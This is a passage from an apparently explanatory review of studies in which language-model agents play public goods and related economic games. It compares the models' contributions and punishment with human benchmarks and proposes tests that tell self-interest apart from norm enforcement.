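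To deter free riding with rewards alone, the group must give each contributor at least 15.4 reward tokens a round and withhold them from free riders. Every member therefore has to pay 15.4 tokens every round, even when everyone contributes. The payments cancel out across the group, but a member who stops rewarding others saves 15.4 tokens a round. Members therefore have a much stronger incentive to leave enforcement to others than they would in a group that relies on punishment.

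Llama's agents may not have needed rewards or punishment to cooperate. They gave 94 percent of their tokens even in a run where each punishment removed one token instead of three. People's contributions declined in Gürerk's own experiment with rewards but no punishment, so it would be surprising if rewards alone had kept Llama's so high. The researchers could test this by running the game without sanctions. They could then restore sanctions and replace one Llama agent with a player who never contributes. The other six might punish that player, withhold rewards, reduce their own contributions as GPT-4o did with o1, or keep giving.

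## Measuring language models against both explanations

In 2026 two researchers, working separately, had small language models play the standard public goods game and compared the results with human data. Neither found the decline in contributions that people show.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* introduces SILICA, a set of tests that Bin Tareaf ran on twelve publicly downloadable models. In its public goods game, four copies of a model play ten rounds with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Most models played 30 of these games.

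Bin Tareaf used an equivalence test to decide whether a model matched people. This test requires evidence that any difference is small, whereas an ordinary significance test may fail to find a difference just because there were too few games. Before running any games, Bin Tareaf decided that a gap of up to 0.10 of the endowment, or two tokens, would count as a match. A model passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its difference from the human average lies within that margin. Llama 3.1, for example, gave 0.55 of its tokens in round one, compared with the human average of 0.50. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.08, so the model passes, even though it reliably gives a little more than people do.

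| Share of tokens given | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Simulated conditional cooperators | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Phi3-mini | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.97 |
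| Gemma2-9B | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Eight of these eleven models passed in round one, and none passed in round ten. (The twelfth model finished only one game.) Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, from three tokens to zero.

The matches in round one are weak evidence that the models behave like people. Qwen3-14B gave half its tokens in rounds one and ten of every game. The human average of one half comes from some people who give everything, some who give nothing and many in between, so an agent that always gives half will match it without resembling any real group. A mismatch in round ten doesn't reveal a motive either, since a perfectly selfish agent would give nothing and also fail to match.

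Bin Tareaf also ran simple programs with known rules through the same game. The conditional cooperators' contributions fell by about 19 percent a round on average, almost exactly the 20 percent expected when players match 80 percent of each other's contributions. Programs that learn from their own payoffs cut their contributions by only 0.03 over the whole game. The lack of a decline in the language models' contributions is therefore evidence against human-like conditional cooperation, but hardly any evidence against slow payoff-based learning.

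Final contributions fell in four models when agents could punish, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest drops, and contributions didn't change in the two that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. But falling contributions could also have provoked the punishment. Several models also gave nearly everything without punishment, so their contributions could hardly rise.

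### A human-like schedule without the decline

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six models from one family, Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models played the game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities, and Teo compared their results with those of the St. Gallen students in that study.

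Teo adapted the strategy method by asking agents what they would give if the others each gave 0 tokens, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. For each extra token from the others, the largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more tokens, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The 7-billion-parameter model gave only 0.25 to 0.34 more, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 0.12 to 0.23.

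In the repeated game, though, the St. Gallen students cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, while contributions from models of every size rose slightly. Teo infers that the models have a rule for responding to others but don't update their beliefs as the game goes on.

A simpler possibility is that an agent gives something even when the others give nothing. Suppose it gives 4 tokens in that case, plus 0.6 for each token the others give on average. Four such agents who start at 10 will stay there, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. If they start at 20, they will fall towards 10. Without the extra 4 tokens, the same agents would go from 10 to 6 to 3.6. A human-like slope therefore doesn't imply a human-like decline, even if the agent updates its beliefs perfectly, because the decline depends just as much on what the agent gives to complete free riders.

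Teo also tested a prompt that stated an 80 percent chance of another round instead of announcing ten rounds, and the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more. Selfish players can sustain full contribution in this game if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, so the increase fits repeated-game self-interest. But a selfish agent that understood the value of future rounds should have stopped contributing when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round", and the same model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings.

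Teo's explanation is that the model recognises a type of game and retrieves a response to it, without working out what its position in the game implies. A prompt with a 20 percent chance of another round would be a good test of this. That game also has no fixed end, but another round is too unlikely for self-interest to sustain contributions. If the model still contributed more than in the ten-round game, it would be reacting to the description rather than the incentive.

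Both papers are single-author preprints. Their models are small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware, so the results are poor evidence about the larger models that companies offer as products.

### The last round in larger models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including several much more capable ones. The results pool ten cooperation games, only three of which are public goods games. The prompt stated the number of rounds.

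Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round one, more than half the time through round nine, and never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 began at 99 to 100 percent and still cooperated about 57 percent of the time in round ten. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

Affonso points out that the Gemini pattern is what Kreps and colleagues' reputation model predicts for a selfish player. The Claude pattern is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake or may not apply backward induction to it. However, the more capable models played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5 percent of the time after a defection. Its 57 percent cooperation rate in round ten may therefore mostly reflect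 how many opponents were still cooperating. If so, the model hardly reacted to the last round, which would fit a conditional norm. The estimates are also imprecise because each model played each opponent only once.

A single game can establish little about how cooperative a model is. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the older models, cooperated 14 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22 percent after its opponent defected. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' version of the Gürerk game, it gave 94 percent of its tokens.

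### Stopping when stopping costs money

A drop in contributions in the last round could come from calculation, or the model could have learned from its training text that players defect at the end. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in a game where it is often a mistake to stop contributing at the end.

Each of the six players has 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of a 120-unit target, a catastrophe may wipe out what everyone has left, with a probability the players know. The group reaches the target exactly if everyone gives 2 every round. Unlike in the linear public goods game, a single contribution can decide the outcome.

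Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. It did this even alongside five programs that always gave 2, so the pool usually ended up 2 units short. Before the tenth round, the model had 22 units left. Giving 2 more would leave it with 20 for certain. Giving nothing would leave it with 22 only if the catastrophe didn't happen, which is worth 2.2 units on average when the risk is 90 percent. Even at a 10 percent risk, giving nothing is worth 19.8 units, slightly less than the 20 it would keep by giving.

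Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B dropped out as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't, so it was apparently deciding by which round it was. But this habit wasn't stable. When they deleted two phrases hinting at an equal split, the model gave far more and its groups began to reach the target.

Bin Tareaf found something similar in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs altered so that cooperating was the most profitable choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds, even though neither a selfish nor an unselfish player gains by defecting.

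### What each explanation predicts

A better test would change one feature of the game at a time and compare the result with what each explanation predicts. Self-interest needs separate predictions for three kinds of agent. An agent with foresight assumes that everyone is selfish and reasons backward from a known final round. An agent that learns may start at any contribution level and stops doing whatever loses it tokens. An agent playing the repeated game is just as selfish but thinks some partners may reward cooperation.

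| Test | Self-interest with foresight | Self-interest with learning | Repeated-game self-interest | Norm enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced last round | Gives nothing in any round | Declines gradually, with no extra drop at the end | Gives until near the end, then stops | Gives about what it expects from others |
| New partners every round | Gives nothing | Declines, as with fixed partners | Gives little or nothing from the start | Gives as much as with fixed partners, if it expects as much from them |
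| Computer partners with preset contributions | Gives nothing | Starts as it would with people, then declines | Gives nothing | Gives little or nothing |
| Random ending | Can give, if another round is likely enough | Declines as before | Can keep giving, with no final drop | Changes only if its expectations do |
| Price of punishment | Never punishes | Stops punishing sooner when it costs more | Punishes only if later gains cover the price | Punishes less at higher prices, but sometimes at a certain loss |
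| Targets of punishment | None | No clear pattern | Anyone likely to give more afterwards | People who gave less than the others |
| Punishment in the last round | None | Rare by then | None | Continues |
| MPCR above 1 | Gives everything | Rises towards everything | Gives everything | Gives everything |

Most rows distinguish between only some of the explanations. For example, contributing nothing when the other players are computers fits three of the four columns, but it rules out the kind of confusion that learning is supposed to remove. As with people, punishment of low contributors in an announced last round is the most informative result.

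Researchers have run a few of these tests on language models. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents play five rounds without punishment, with no two agents meeting twice. The agents contributed 5.9 of their 20 tokens on average, and contributions stayed close to that level. Neither foresight nor repeated-game self-interest predicts these steady contributions. The learning account predicts a decline, although five rounds may be too few to see one.

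The same researchers also ran Fehr and Gächter's game with fixed groups and punishment. Agents who had given at least the group average received 52 percent of punishments, and punished agents gave no more afterward than unpunished ones. Adding "You will not meet these people again" to the prompt reduced how often agents contributed anything by 11.5 percentage points. This drop is consistent with repeated-game self-interest, but the groups stayed together for all ten rounds despite the added sentence, so it is not a true test of stranger matching.

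In Teo's experiment, three of the smaller models punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the reverse. Revenge doesn't explain the antisocial punishment of high contributors, since agents who had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round. But the pattern changed when Teo reworded the prompt, and the software counted any reply it couldn't read as no punishment. Teo treats the result as something to replicate.

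None of these three punishment experiments (Bin Tareaf's, Teo's, and Liu and colleagues') varied the price of punishing, so they can't show whether agents would pay more to punish than they could hope to recover.

### When contributing is the selfish choice

The last row of the table is meant to identify agents that are reciting a familiar result. It doesn't separate self-interest from norm enforcement, because both predict that agents will give everything.

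Suppose the MPCR is 1.2 in a group of four. Each token given returns 1.2 tokens to every player, including the giver. If all four players give their 20 tokens, each earns 96. A player who gives nothing while the others give everything earns 92. Nobody has a reason to hold back in any round, including the last.

A researcher can then run the same wording with an MPCR of 0.4 and of 1.2. An agent that contributes nothing at 0.4 and everything at 1.2 is responding to the payoffs. One that gives half in both games probably gives half by default. One that gives less and less at 1.2, or stops in the last round, is reproducing the usual experimental result in a game where contributing everything would earn it the most. An agent that gives everything in both games could be following a norm or a fixed rule, and distinguishing the two would require other rows.

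In this variant, the player who gives nothing earns 92, while the three contributors earn only 72 each. Free riding still puts a player ahead of the group, even though it lowers that player's own earnings. An agent that wants to come first would therefore free ride at any MPCR, so the prompt shouldn't show ranks or mention winning. Models also shouldn't be expected to contribute exactly 100 percent, since people hold some tokens back in such games too.

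Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, came close to running this test. They had three agents play with the pool multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, which makes the MPCR 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97. They report that the agents drifted towards defection at the end of games, but free riding was the selfish choice at all three values. A multiplier of 3.6 would have made contributing the selfish choice and shown whether the drift depended on the incentive.

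Bin Tareaf used the same idea in the ultimatum game. Two agents divided 100 points, and the responder received 40 if it rejected the offer. A responder who wants the most points should therefore reject anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Researchers usually report a similar cut-off for people, who get nothing when they reject. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points.

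### Reading one agent's results

This table illustrates how the rows work together when a researcher runs all of them on one model. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Ten announced rounds, fixed partners | 16 tokens in rounds 1 to 9, 3 in round 10 |
| New partners every round | 5 tokens throughout |
| Computer partners with preset contributions | 1 token throughout |
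| Random ending, 80 percent chance of another round | 16 tokens throughout |
| Punishment when one token removes three | 2 tokens spent on each low contributor in early rounds |
| Punishment when one token removes one | None |
| Targets of punishment | Nine in ten had given less than the group average |
| Punishment in round 10 | None |
| MPCR of 1.2 | 20 tokens in every round |

The drop in the agent's contributions in round ten suggests that it is less cooperative than its average contributions imply. The agent doesn't seem to be copying a decline it has read about, because it kept contributing everything when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 1.2, which made contributing profitable for the agent itself.

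Foresight with selfish partners can't explain why the agent contributed 16 tokens in round one. Learning can't explain why contributions held steady for nine rounds and then collapsed, or why the agent gave computers almost nothing from the start. Norm enforcement can explain whom the agent punished, but it predicts some punishment in the last round.

Self-interest in a repeated game fits the agent's behavior best. The agent contributes when cooperation in later rounds is at stake, and it punishes only when punishment costs little and enough rounds remain to recover that cost.

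The exception is the 5 tokens it gives to new partners, compared with 1 to computers. The four extra tokens could come from a weak norm or from doubt about whether the partners really are new. To test this, the researcher could announce a single round, so that there are no later rounds in which to meet the same partners, and vary what the agent expects the others to give. If the agent still gave about 5 tokens, and gave more when it expected the others to give more, a norm would better explain that part of its behaviour.

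### What the prompt can do to the results

In real data, the prompt alone can produce any of these patterns. Liu and colleagues found that agents gave almost nothing when the instructions told them to maximise their final earnings. When a neutral instruction told them to decide how to use their tokens, they gave something in 85 percent of decisions. Free riding by an agent that was told to earn as much as possible isn't evidence that it would be selfish without that instruction, because the agent is doing what it was told.

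Leaving the goal out doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has to guess what the tokens are for. Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk of catastrophe, where giving leaves the giver with fewer units and helps nobody. The table shows how many of its 40 units each model gave.

| | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
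| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, so the models may have given partly out of obedience. But removing that wording made little difference. Three of the four models that had been giving cut back sharply only when the prompt said that their own payoff was all that mattered. Their contributions without that instruction look like a default and can't count as evidence of concern for the group.

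It would therefore be sensible to run every test twice, once telling the agent to maximise its own payoff and once giving it no goal. The first version shows whether the agent can work out which choice earns it the most, but only the second can show what it does when left to choose.

Memorisation is harder to remove. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognised each experiment, but their answers did not predict how they played. A new cover story may not help, because a model can recognise the structure of a game behind unfamiliar words. Changing the payoffs so that reproducing the famous result becomes unprofitable is a stronger check.

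Small changes in presentation can also change how much a model cooperates. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of 71 such changes had a significant effect, but a researcher who tries only one layout can't know whether that layout affected the result. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence saying that the agent dislikes earning less than others. About half of the versions raised contributions, and about half lowered them.

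### Identical partners and worthless tokens

Most of these experiments fill a group with copies of one model. If all the copies give half their tokens every round, nobody can tell whether they are matching or ignoring each other. Success among copies also doesn't always carry over to mixed groups. In the collective-risk game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups with a Qwen3-235B agent in place of one of the six reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

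Copies also create a problem for the theory, because an agent that knew its partners were copies of itself might reason that they would all choose alike. Even a selfish agent would then contribute, since in the standard game it would get 32 tokens if they all gave everything and 20 if they all gave nothing. Scripted partners avoid this problem, as long as the agent doesn't suspect that they are programs that gain nothing from its contributions.

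Finally, the tokens in these games are worth nothing to a language model. People in the laboratory take their earnings home, so they give something up when they contribute or punish. A model that spends three tokens to punish a free rider only changes a number in its prompt. Its punishment is therefore weak evidence that it is willing to bear costs, and its contributions are weak evidence of generosity. Free riding is also weak evidence of self-interest, because the model gains nothing by keeping its tokens.

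Researchers could make the tokens matter by giving them a use in a larger task. For example, each agent could have a set of problems to solve and buy attempts with the tokens it has left after the game. An agent that punished free riders in the last round would then have fewer attempts at its own problems.
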